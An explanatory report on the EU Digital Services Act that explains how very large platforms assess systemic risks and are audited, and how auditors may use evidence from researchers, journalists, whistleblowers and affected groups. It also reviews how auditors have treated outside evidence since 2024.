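# Outside evidence in audits of online platforms: what researchers, journalists, whistleblowers and affected groups can add

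## How large online platforms are assessed and audited

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 European Union law that governs online services such as social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines. Its strictest rules apply only to the largest services. A company that runs one must work out each year what harm the service may do to society, take steps to reduce that harm, and pay an independent firm to check whether it has complied. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the companies and can fine them.

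University researchers test large online platforms, journalists investigate them, employees sometimes disclose what they have seen at work, and associations of users or parents collect complaints. These sources provide *outside evidence*, which is information relevant to an audit that neither the audited company nor its auditor produced. Auditors may use it under rules the Commission has set in a separate regulation on audits.

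### The services covered

The threshold for the strict rules is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, averaged over six months. The DSA text published by the Council of the EU counts anyone who looks at the service as a user, with or without an account. The strict duties start four months after the Commission designates the service and notifies the company. If a service stays under the threshold for a year, the Commission must end the designation, as it did for the pornography site Stripchat in May 2025. The law distinguishes very large online platforms from very large online search engines, but both have the same duties to assess risks and submit to audits, and "very large platform" is a short name for both.

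The European Commission made the first nineteen designations in April 2023. Its press release *Digital Services Act* (2023) lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Amazon's store, Wikipedia and Google Search among them. Later designations included shopping services such as Temu and Shein, and several pornography sites. WhatsApp was added in January 2026 because of one feature, Channels, which had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land.

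On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list, bringing the total to 28 services, three of them search engines. The list gives Reddit 57.2 million monthly users in the EU and Roblox, a platform on which people make and play games, 46.6 million. It gives ChatGPT 159.1 million, which covers only the chatbot's search function, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

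Reddit and Roblox were straightforward cases, since both let users post publicly. ChatGPT is harder to classify under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes it as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web when it responds to a prompt. Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German social science institute GESIS, noted in a keynote that the DSA has no separate category for very large AI services, as Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. The three companies have until January 2027 to meet the strict duties, so no DSA audit of their services exists yet.

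### Four groups of systemic risk

A company must assess *systemic risks*, which are risks to society that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. Article 34 of the DSA sorts them into four groups.

1. **The spread of illegal content.** This includes illegal goods. The Commission fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 because, in Hajdari's account, it had failed to curb sales of illegal and counterfeit products.
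2. **Harm to fundamental rights**, among them privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child. People can, for instance, file abusive reports against a critic's lawful posts so that the platform removes them.
3. **Harm to civic discourse, elections or public security.** Fake accounts that push a candidate before a vote are the usual worry. In December 2024 the Commission ordered TikTok to retain data in connection with the Romanian elections.
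4. **Gender-based violence and harm to public health, to minors, or to people's physical and mental well-being.** TikTok lets minors set their accounts to "public". The Maltese data protection authority's notice, IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), explains that strangers, even those without a TikTok account, may then be able to see what a child posts.

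For each risk, the company must assess how severe and how probable the harm is. It must also examine whether these parts of the service contribute: the recommender system (the software that picks and orders what each user sees), content moderation, the terms of use and their enforcement, advertising, and data handling. The company must also consider differences between countries and languages, and lawful content where it adds to a risk.

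These groups of risks are far too broad to test directly. Nobody can run an experiment on "mental well-being" as such, for example. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) proposed that auditors break each risk into scenarios that name an affected person, a harm and the part of the platform involved. In one of their scenarios, a young adult in a personal crisis has a social media timeline that shows an excessive amount of material about self-harm. Researchers and auditors can both measure how often that happens. The choice of scenarios matters a great deal, because a harm will go unmeasured if nobody has written a scenario for it.

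### One platform's yearly cycle

X, formerly Twitter, has about 115 million monthly users in the EU and was among the first services designated. Its 2025 round shows the order of the steps.

The cycle begins with the **risk assessment**, which X must carry out at least once a year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. X must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request.

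The company must then **mitigate** the risks it has identified. Article 35 requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and lists many options, such as redesigning a feature, changing the rules or their enforcement, putting more resources into moderation, adjusting the recommender system or verifying users' ages. The company chooses which measures to take within those limits. It must also consider their side effects on fundamental rights, since removing a lot of lawful speech is itself harmful.

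The **independent audit** under Article 37 covers the risk assessment and all the other duties in the DSA's third chapter, such as handling complaints and labelling advertisements, as well as any codes of conduct the company has signed up to. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion on a duty, it must explain why. This is usually called a *disclaimer of opinion*. The accounting firm BDO was X's auditor for 2025, and its report is dated 1 September, according to X's reply to the audit (X, 2025).

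That reply is the **audit implementation report**. A company whose audit is less than fully positive has one month to write it. The company may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any measures it has taken instead. X issued its report the same September.

Article 42 governs **publication**. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it with the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the implementation report and information about any consultations it held. It may remove confidential passages from the public version, but regulators receive the full text. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) records that the very large platforms published their 2025 documents in late November. BDO had finished its work on X almost three months earlier. An outsider who finds a mistake in the published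 documents can report it to the Commission immediately, but can influence only the next audit.

**Supervision** by the Commission continues throughout this process, and the Commission can act before it is complete. It can request information, open proceedings, issue preliminary findings (a provisional statement that the company has broken the law, to which the company may reply) and fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing binding commitments with the Commission before the final decision, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). X received its first request for information in October 2023, more than a year before any company had published a DSA audit. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) dates the first round of audits to the end of 2024.

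In January 2026, the Commission opened a new investigation into X, focused on the risks linked to the deployment of Grok, an AI tool, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The concern, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, is that Grok generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. They report that X acknowledged in its next risk assessment that AI features can make such images cheaper to produce, but treated the images mostly as material made elsewhere and brought to the platform. If that reading is right, an auditor who relied only on X's own description of the risk could easily have missed the part that the Commission was investigating.

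The national regulators and the Commission, together as the European Board for Digital Services, must also report every year on the most prominent systemic risks across all the companies. Poland's regulator, UKE, announced the first report in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025). The Board's second report, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), followed in July 2026.

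### Who examines the platform, and who pays

People use the word "audit" for anything from a company's internal review to a newspaper's experiment with fake accounts, so it helps to ask who does the work and who pays for it.

| | Company's own assessment | Contracted audit | Examination without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The platform's staff | A firm that the platform chooses | Researchers, journalists, civil society groups |
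| Who pays | The platform | The platform | Universities, public funders, foundations, news outlets, members |
| What they can see | Internal data and systems | Internal data and systems, with the company's help | What the service displays, what users or insiders hand over, and some internal data for approved researchers |
| Duty to report | Yes, under the DSA | Yes, under the DSA | Usually none |

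The auditor must be independent, yet the European Commission's regulation on audits defines an auditing organisation as one that the audited company "has contracted". The DSA has rules to limit this conflict of interest. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not sell the company other services related to the matters under audit in the year before or after the audit, and it may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

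A company can still change auditors when it dislikes an audit opinion. X hired BDO after its previous auditor, FTI Consulting, had been relatively critical, and the DSA Observatory sees the switch as a way to avoid the recommendations. Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate. But an auditor paid by a platform can still find against it. FTI Consulting also audits Pornhub, which refuses to introduce site-wide age checks, and Scott and Jahangir report that the firm has rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors two years in a row.

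The Commission belongs in none of the three columns, because it has legal powers that no auditor or researcher has. The platforms also pay for its supervision, through a yearly fee of up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income, but they cannot choose or replace their supervisor.

People who work without a contract don't risk losing a client, but they have no right to enter the company's offices and often know little about what data it holds. They may also have their own interests, since campaign groups need supporters and newspapers need readers. The European Commission (2023) mentions public scrutiny in the first recital of the audit regulation as one of the DSA's other means of holding platforms to account. It is harder to decide how much the audit itself should draw on outsiders' work.

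### Stakeholders and third parties

A *stakeholder* is someone the service affects, or someone who represents people it affects. A *third party* is any outsider with information about the service. A teenager whose feed fills up with diet videos is a stakeholder even if she can't explain how it works, while a computer scientist measuring that feed from another continent is a third party who may have no stake in it.

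Under the DSA, a company assessing its risks should test its assumptions with the groups most affected and, where appropriate, involve their representatives, independent experts and civil society organisations. The audit report must list the third parties the auditor consulted.

One actor can be both. For example, a union might represent content moderators, the workers who review posts that users or software have flagged, at a contractor that serves a very large platform. The union is a stakeholder because the platform company's decisions affect its members. If the company decides to reduce a risk by having violent videos reviewed faster, the moderators must watch more of them per shift.

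The union can also help the auditor check what the platform reports about its moderators. Under Article 42, the platform must publish how many people it assigns to moderation in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and the training and support they receive. Suppose the platform reports thirty Slovak-speaking moderators, but the union says most of them spend their shifts on Czech posts. This is a factual claim from a third party, and the auditor can check it by asking for the rosters.

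The auditor should ask the union different questions in each role. When the union speaks for its members, the auditor should ask how many of the moderators belong to it and whether it has consulted them. When it makes a claim about rosters, the auditor should ask how it knows and whether the records support the claim. A union that represents nearly every moderator can still be wrong about the rosters. If it is in the middle of a pay dispute, the auditor should check the claim carefully but not dismiss it for that reason.

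On 4 December 2026 the Commission began a six-week call for views on how the DSA has performed. Its subjects include the role of outside groups in enforcement, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). Those groups have gaps in their knowledge. By Bruns's account, Weller said in her keynote that researchers still do not know many things about the platforms, and that what they do know leans towards the most active and visible users. The company, meanwhile, decides what goes into most of the files that its auditor reads. What can an auditor learn from people outside the contract that it could not learn from those files?

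## When evidence from outside the company counts in an audit

An auditor who reads only the company's files can check whether they agree with each other, but will find it much harder to judge whether they match what happens on the service. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), or the *audit regulation* for short, sets out what else an auditor must or may look at. The Commission adopted it in October 2023, and it applies directly in every EU country. None of its eighteen articles is devoted to outside evidence, so an auditor has to read several of them together.

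### Why look beyond the company's files

The argument for outside evidence begins with the auditor's reliance on the company for information. Before the audit procedures start, the company must send the auditor a description of its internal controls (the checks it runs to keep itself within the law), an explanation of its systems, and the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. The auditor must base its *audit criteria*, the standards against which it judges the company, on these benchmarks.

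The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but sets no number. Facebook's benchmark starts with a 24-hour geo-block after seven infringements in a year, according to Daniel Holznagel, a German lawyer who wrote about the first audits for the DSA Observatory. An auditor who adopts that benchmark will check whether Facebook acts after seven infringements, but may never ask whether that threshold is too high.

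Auditors start from the company's figures, but they disagree with some of their critics about how far they may depart from them. *Internet Regulation Updater*, a briefing from the accounting firm Deloitte, notes that the final rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could replace management's criteria with their own, although auditors may still comment on those criteria. Holznagel replies that the criterion is the DSA itself, and that a company can supply the metrics but cannot decide what the law means.

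The company may also leave things out. The audit regulation defines a *misstatement* as an omission, misrepresentation or error in what the company gives the auditor, whether or not it is intentional. Unintentional omissions are probably harder to catch, since nobody is hiding anything. A platform records what happens on its own systems. Someone who gives up halfway through a complaint form never files a complaint, and a girl who stops eating after months of watching diet videos doesn't report this to the app, though her doctor or school may know.

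Outsiders make mistakes too, but they tend to make different ones from the company. Suppose a company's own assessment misses 30 percent of the serious problems on its service, while outside researchers miss 60 percent. The researchers are much less thorough, but if the two sets of errors are independent, adding their findings reduces the share of problems that nobody finds from 30 to 18 percent (0.3 × 0.6).

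That gain depends on the outsiders' errors being independent of the company's. Researchers who can study only the data a company selects for them will tend to miss what the company missed. In the worst case they miss all of it, and the share stays at 30 percent. Outsiders also raise false alarms, which take up the auditor's time. On this argument, an auditor therefore has reason to check outside material, but not to take it on trust.

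A serious objection to all this is that auditors already have a legal right to see everything they need. The right covers premises, data (including personal data), documents, IT systems, testing environments, staff and subcontractors, and auditors can ask for more at any point in the audit. Anna Morandini, a doctoral researcher at the European University Institute, wrote in the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* that only the Commission has comparable access, and that researchers get less. Auditors may also test the live service, for instance by collecting data from it automatically. So if a campaign group can discover something with a hundred fake accounts, an auditor with the server logs could presumably discover it faster and measure it better.

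For many questions, a company's internal records are the best evidence. If an auditor wants to know how a recommender system weighs a "like" against a comment, the code and its documentation are better evidence than anything an outsider could infer from a feed. But a right of access helps only an auditor who knows what to ask for, and an audit under the EU's Digital Services Act has to cover dozens of duties in a year. The right also extends only to what the company and its contractors hold, which excludes evidence such as a user's medical records.

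Even the access a company gives its auditors can mislead them. The regulation's definition of a misstatement includes errors and omissions in the testing environment that the company provides, so the Commission evidently thought that a test version might not behave like the real service. Companies may also dispute how much access auditors should get. Morandini reports that Google argued it should decide whether disclosing personal data to an auditor is necessary and proportionate, because data protection law makes it responsible for that data.

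The objection is therefore strong against replacing internal records with outside evidence, but much weaker against using outside evidence to decide which records to request and which parts of the service to test.

### What can serve as audit evidence

Article 2(6) of the audit regulation defines audit evidence as "any information" that an auditor uses to support its findings, conclusions and opinion. Documents, databases, interviews and tests are only examples, and it makes no difference who produced the information. Recital 31, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, confirms that the same quality standards apply to evidence from the company and from elsewhere. Recitals help people interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. A parent's screenshot can therefore be audit evidence, judged by the same standards as a company's internal dashboard, which may not meet them.

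The definition allows any information to count as audit evidence but does not require the auditor to use any of it. It is also slightly circular, because information becomes audit evidence when the auditor uses it. An auditor who ignores a study has therefore not excluded any evidence in the legal sense.

Article 11 requires the evidence behind a conclusion to be relevant, sufficient and reliable. Suppose a platform tells its auditor that everyone who reports illegal content receives a confirmation, as the DSA requires, but a Portuguese consumer association has collected sixty complaints from people who say they received none.

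The complaints are *relevant* because they concern the duty that the auditor is checking. The auditor decides whether they are *reliable*, using its "professional judgment and scepticism". For example, some complainants may have missed confirmations that went to their spam folders. The complaints are not *sufficient*, because the auditor can infer almost nothing about the failure rate from sixty complainants among perhaps millions of people who reported something. It can estimate that rate by drawing its own sample of reports.

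Outside material can also help an auditor judge the company's evidence. Under recital 31, auditors should assess its reliability against alternative sources where appropriate. If the platform's logs show that it sent confirmations to all sixty people, either the logs or the complaints are wrong, and the auditor has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

Article 11 applies only to evidence on which the auditor bases a conclusion. Information that prompts the auditor to look at something does not have to meet the same standard. An anonymous tip that is far too weak to support a finding that the platform broke the law may still justify an afternoon of testing.

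### How outside evidence changes the risk analysis

Auditors must reach their conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. They must therefore accept some *audit risk*, the risk of a wrong conclusion about whether the company complies. Article 9 requires them to analyse this risk and its three components for every duty before they start testing.

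*Inherent risk* is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the service itself, its use and context, and the nature of the duty. A video app popular with thirteen-year-olds has a high inherent risk of failing in its duty to protect minors, however careful the company is. *Control risk* is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent, detect and correct a misstatement in time. *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor misses a misstatement that matters. The auditor can only estimate inherent and control risk, but it can lower detection risk by testing more or better.

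Financial auditors commonly combine the three in a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Auditors decide how much audit risk they can accept, estimate inherent and control risk, and then work out how much detection risk that allows. The audit regulation also covers inherent, control and detection risk, but it does not require auditors to multiply them or meet a target percentage.

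In the example of the platform that must confirm reports of illegal content, the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. It puts inherent risk at 0.8, because people send huge numbers of reports in many languages, and control risk at 0.5, because the company's monitoring seems decent. It can therefore tolerate a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 percent.

Now a credible outside report shows that the monitoring counts a confirmation as sent even when the recipient's mail server rejects it. The auditor raises control risk to 0.9, which lowers tolerable detection risk to 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9), or about 6.9 percent.

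This affects how many reports the auditor must check. Suppose the auditor will tolerate a failure rate of at most 5 percent. If the true rate is exactly 5 percent, the probability that a random sample of *n* reports contains no failures is 0.95ⁿ. The auditor needs a sample large enough to bring that probability below its tolerable detection risk.

| | Before the outside report | After it |
|---|---|---|
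| Inherent risk | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Control risk | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tolerable detection risk | 12.5% | about 6.9% |
| Items that must all come back clean | 41 | 52 |

Increasing the sample from 41 items to 52 is a surprisingly small change, given that the auditor has just learned that the company's monitoring hardly works. The outside report should also change the kind of test. If the log marks rejected emails as sent, 52 clean entries are no more reassuring than 41, so the auditor would do better to send some reports itself from ordinary email accounts and see which arrive. Outside information can also help the auditor choose what to sample. Article 12 requires an auditor who draws a sample to consider, as appropriate, concerns about particular groups such as minors or minorities, and people outside the company may know which groups are having trouble.

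In a financial audit, all three risks in the formula concern errors in the accounts. In the audit regulation, inherent risk concerns non-compliance, while control and detection risk concern misstatements by the company, so it isn't clear that multiplying them gives a meaningful probability. The sampling step also needs many similar items. It works for reports of illegal content, but a platform produces only one assessment of its effect on elections each year. The formula still shows that the less an auditor can trust the company's controls, the more work the auditor must do itself.

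Article 9 also requires the auditor's risk analysis to take into account, where applicable, information such as earlier audits of the service, reports by the European Board for Digital Services, Commission guidance, and published audits of similar platforms. An auditor of TikTok should therefore know what auditors have found at Instagram. The list also covers "other appropriate information", which could include a university study or a press investigation.

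The auditor must update its risk analysis, even after testing has begun, if new audit evidence materially changes the risk. A study published in the eighth month of an audit can therefore still affect the result. The audit report must describe any change of method.

### When doubts oblige the auditor to test

In every DSA audit, the auditor must test the company's internal controls and analyse documents and data to assess compliance with each duty. Under Article 10, it must test compliance directly, for example by running an experiment on the recommender system, only when it considers such tests necessary or has *reasonable doubts* about the information it is assessing, particularly information from the company. It must then also adapt its methods to get the evidence it needs. Articles 13 and 14 apply the same rule on tests to systemic risk assessments and the measures that follow from them.

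This is the point at which outside information can create a duty. Under Article 10(4), reasonable doubts arise in particular in any of these situations:

- the auditor's own professional judgment and scepticism lead it to doubt the information;
- there are "external indications pointing to audit risks";
- events during the audit, such as a crisis, require the company to take further action in order to comply.

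The first situation depends on whether the auditor actually has doubts, but in the second the law treats the doubt as present once the indication exists, so the auditor must test even if it has no doubts of its own.

Holznagel calls the threshold "questionable" and points out that it is only a minimum, so auditors may also test algorithms they have no doubts about.

### Can a newspaper report be an external indication?

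Suppose a platform tells its auditor that it has stopped recommending extreme diet videos to minors. A newspaper then sets up ten accounts with a stated age of fourteen, and within a week the platform recommends such videos to eight of them. Does the auditor now have to test the recommender system?

The regulation's examples of external indications are reports by the European Board for Digital Services, Commission guidance, and audit reports issued under codes of conduct or crisis protocols. All of these are official or come out of procedures under the DSA, and the examples do not include newspapers or NGOs.

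Morandini's summary of the rule mentions only Board reports and Commission guidelines. She doesn't argue that the list ends there, but there is a decent case for reading it that narrowly. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase in light of the examples that accompany it. Very large platforms also attract critical coverage every day, and if each article automatically created reasonable doubts, newspapers would in effect set the auditor's work programme. Finally, under Article 13(4), auditors "may" use published research by vetted researchers, who have a regulator's approval to receive internal data. It would be odd if an auditor could ignore their research but had to respond to a campaign group's.

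Holznagel reads the phrase more widely, counting the opening of an official investigation and "substantive stakeholder feedback" as external indications. He also asks how an auditor could have no reasonable doubts about recommender systems, given what researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have already reported.

The wording supports Holznagel's reading. The phrase "in particular" introduces the official examples, and in ordinary legal drafting it means the list is incomplete. The comparison with Article 13(4) is also weaker than it looks, because that provision concerns the information an auditor analyses when it assesses compliance, while Article 10(4) concerns when the auditor must investigate more closely. An auditor could decline to rely on the newspaper's figure of eight accounts in ten and still have to run its own test.

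The text also addresses the worry about a flood of press coverage. It requires an external indication to point to an *audit risk*, the risk that the auditor will reach a wrong conclusion about a particular duty. A dated experiment that contradicts a statement in the auditor's file meets this requirement, but a column calling a platform toxic does not.

In many audits the two readings would produce the same result, because a properly sceptical auditor that read the newspaper's report would have doubts of its own, and those are enough under Article 10(4). The results differ when an auditor reads the report and has no doubts. A firm rule would be most useful in that situation, since the platform chose the auditor and pays its fee.

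### Vetted researchers and everyone else

Articles 13(3) and 14(3) list what auditors must analyse when they check a company's risk assessment and its measures against the risks. Most of this evidence comes from the company, such as its reports, supporting documents and employees' answers. But the articles also list "other relevant evidence, including based on information made available by the audited provider". The word "including" implies that relevant evidence can also come from outside the company.

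The next paragraph of each article includes published work by vetted researchers among the things auditors "may" use "as appropriate". This matches recital 92 of the DSA (in the text published by the Council of the EU), under which auditors should be able to use "other sources of objective information, including studies by vetted researchers". Different kinds of outside material are treated as follows.

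| Outside material | What the audit regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Reports by the European Board for Digital Services and Commission guidance | **Required:** the auditor must take them into account where they exist and apply |
| Published audits of similar platforms | **Required** in the risk analysis, where applicable; **permitted** when judging the company's risk assessment |
| Data and documents from other signatories of a code of conduct | **Required:** the company must pass them to the auditor, where applicable |
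| Published data and research by vetted researchers | **Permitted** |
| Other research, NGO studies, press reports, whistleblower disclosures | **Unmentioned** by name; usable if they meet the quality standards |
| Meetings with outside experts or affected groups | **Not required;** if the auditor consults someone, the report must give the name, the date and the input |

When a company signs a code of conduct, the other signatories may include advertisers or civil society groups. Article 17 requires the company to give the auditor relevant material that these signatories have prepared. The auditor is therefore entitled to this outside evidence, but receives it through the company.

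Civil society groups tried to change the row on other research before the rules became final. The Commission published a draft on 5 May 2023 and received 44 replies in four weeks. One reply, *The DSA’s Delegated Acts should strengthen a diverse auditing ecosystem* (2023), came from AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two non-profits that test platforms' algorithms. They called contracted audits "second-party" audits and work by people without a contract "third-party" audits, and argued that third-party audits had already exposed serious problems. As an example, they cited an investigation of TikTok's restrictions in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which formed the basis of a US Senate letter to TikTok's chief executive.

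The two organisations welcomed the draft's reference to vetted researchers but asked that auditors also consider evidence from researchers who are not vetted. They also proposed funding more third-party audits, possibly from the supervisory fees that platforms already pay. Both groups do this kind of work and stood to benefit, but that doesn't make the request unreasonable. Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, made much the same point on behalf of the German think tank SNV. They wanted the rules to cover "all types of research", and to encourage or even require auditors to consult affected groups and independent experts.

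The Commission did not take up the request, and the final text still names only vetted researchers. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) summarises the replies on deadlines, benchmarks and the level of assurance, among other subjects, but does not mention this request. Morandini notes in her DSA Observatory article that the Commission also did not adopt a proposal for a consultation period in which journalists, NGOs and researchers could submit information that auditors would have to consider. An auditor may read whatever outsiders send but does not have to reply.

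The Commission named only vetted researchers, although at first they had no studies to offer. Liesenfeld (2024) observed in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* that no research based on the DSA's data access rights existed yet. The Commission did not mention the years of work by universities, newspapers and NGOs.

The DSA requires companies to identify systemic risks "diligently". Liesenfeld argues that a company may breach this duty if it disregards a study that gives sufficient evidence of a risk and that it could reasonably have found. Even a single study could be enough to require the company to investigate, though the company could still disagree if it gave reasons. She thinks research by people without vetted status can also have this effect, although its legal significance is less clear.

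She does not think the audit rules themselves create such a duty, because auditors' use of research is voluntary. But Article 13 requires auditors to examine which sources of information the company used, whether and how it relied on scientific insights, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. If Liesenfeld is right about diligence, it is hard to see how an auditor could do this properly without knowing what research was available. An auditor who doesn't know the research may think a risk assessment is thorough because it cites many studies, and not notice that it omits a relevant one.

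## How auditors have treated outside evidence since 2024

The audit regulation lets auditors use almost any outside evidence but requires them to consider very little of it. Auditors have applied it in three rounds of audits, and the companies published the reports in late 2024, 2025 and 2026. These reports contain little sign that research, press coverage, users' complaints or insiders' accounts affected the auditors' conclusions. Where the Commission was investigating a platform, most auditors gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

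### Who audits whom, and with what results

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. EY audited the Google and Meta services, Apple's App Store, Pinterest and Snapchat. KPMG audited TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon's store, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, Bing, Booking.com and Zalando. Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, and X hired FTI Consulting.

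John Albert of the DSA Observatory reviewed the nineteen opinions on Articles 34 and 35, which cover risk assessment and mitigation. Most were positive or positive with comments. Four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received disclaimers of opinion, and only X received negative conclusions. When auditors commented, they mostly asked for better paperwork. Deloitte advised Booking.com, and EY advised Google Search, to write clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but neither auditor said that a particular feature should have had one.

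KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of audits, which covered 23 services, with the first. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 percent and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. The rest were positive with comments. But a single negative conclusion makes a service's overall opinion negative, even if the auditor is satisfied with everything else. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion in the second round, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an article by KPMG staff. Snapchat's was positive with comments and Stripchat's was positive.

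The percentages also need careful reading. KPMG's three categories add up to 100 percent, so it must have either left out the duties on which auditors gave no conclusion or counted them under one of the three. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a legal study of all nineteen first-round reports, found about 40 negative conclusions out of nearly 1,200, or roughly 3 percent. Booking.com and X received 26 of them, so a change at one or two services can move the total a lot.

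Companies had not published all the third-round documents by 1 December 2026, as Scott and Jahangir note, so comparable totals are not yet available.

### What the auditors examined

Most of the auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) explains that auditors using the standard can inspect documents, watch a procedure, repeat it themselves, question knowledgeable people "inside or outside the entity", or ask third parties to confirm a fact. The accounting firms' own professional standard therefore provides for outside evidence.

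Auditors seem to have rarely used outside evidence. Zornetta found that most audits relied heavily on the platforms' internal documents and processes, with little independent testing. BDO's 2025 audit of X shows the same pattern in the procedures it lists for duties such as offering a feed without profiling. BDO questioned X's staff, inspected X's material and concluded that X complied. It also confirmed that X had an audit report with all the parts the law requires, including a list of the third parties the auditor consulted. BDO checked that the report had this list but recorded nothing about whether the auditor had consulted the right people.

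Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, gives an example of outside information that an auditor apparently missed. Very large platforms must offer users a recommender system that does not profile them. NGOs had pointed out that selecting this option on Facebook and Instagram was "non-sticky", meaning the selection did not last. EY does not mention the problem in its audits, although an auditor could have looked for it with an ordinary phone and account.

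The public reports may understate what auditors read. X's published version of the BDO audit omits even the names of many documents the auditors inspected. Albert notes that researchers have repeatedly struggled to work out which evidence auditors relied on. But if outside studies had changed auditors' minds, the auditors would probably have said so in at least some of the reports.

### EY on YouTube and FTI on X

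Auditors differed most on how critically they read companies' own files. To check YouTube's risk assessment under Article 34, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and YouTube's reasons for the probability and severity it gave each risk. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned those criteria or formed its own view of YouTube's risks.

EY also compared the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system with YouTube's public description of it, and found that the main parameters matched. It then declined to give an opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel thinks, reasonably, that these risks are a reason to test the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn.

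FTI was much more sceptical of X. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the data-related risks, but never produced it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI objected that X counted this policy only as a way to reduce risk, without considering whether leaving the posts up also increased it.

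FTI also tested parts of the service. According to FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit*, X stated that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI found in a test that it was available worldwide. X had therefore described its own system incorrectly, though the wider availability did not break the law.

FTI needed no outside evidence for any of this. It found gaps in X's documents and ran its own tests, which any of the other auditors could have done. Its method worked less well when X's internal processes looked adequate. The DSA requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data, and Zornetta recounts that FTI found X compliant on the basis of X's internal processes. The Commission had provisionally found the opposite on 12 July 2024, about six weeks before FTI finished, and confirmed this in December 2025. FTI could have learned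 a lot by talking to researchers whose applications X had rejected.

### How the audits handled algorithms and transparency data

Solarova and colleagues examined how auditors checked duties that depend on algorithms. In the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all, they coded the auditors' methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusions on three subjects.

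| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Left TikTok's ability to determine age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
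| Do not target advertising using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used | Tested that the system blocked advertisements containing banned keywords |

Auditors checked compliance with the same legal duty in quite different ways, even within one firm. EY checked whether YouTube's options changed the recommendations, but on Facebook and Instagram it checked only whether people could find the options. None of the three checks on sensitive data could rule out that an advertiser had reached people with diabetes, for example, through an innocent-looking interest in sugar-free recipes.

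The study covers only four reports, three of them by EY, and can describe only what the auditors wrote down. Its researchers recommend running simulated accounts on the live service and recording how the algorithm responds, a method they specialise in. They observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its work, while the other platforms received positive conclusions for poorly supported claims. That pattern would be worrying, but it depends on a single platform, and Zornetta's table has no negative conclusions for TikTok, only partial ones.

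Zornetta studied whether auditors had verified the figures that platforms publish about their content moderation. The auditors had found mistakes. Only twelve of the nineteen services fully met the duty to publish a general transparency report. EY noted that Facebook and Instagram had not reported restrictions on users' ability to earn money from their posts. FTI found that X had left out the grounds for users' complaints and the error rates of its automated moderation.

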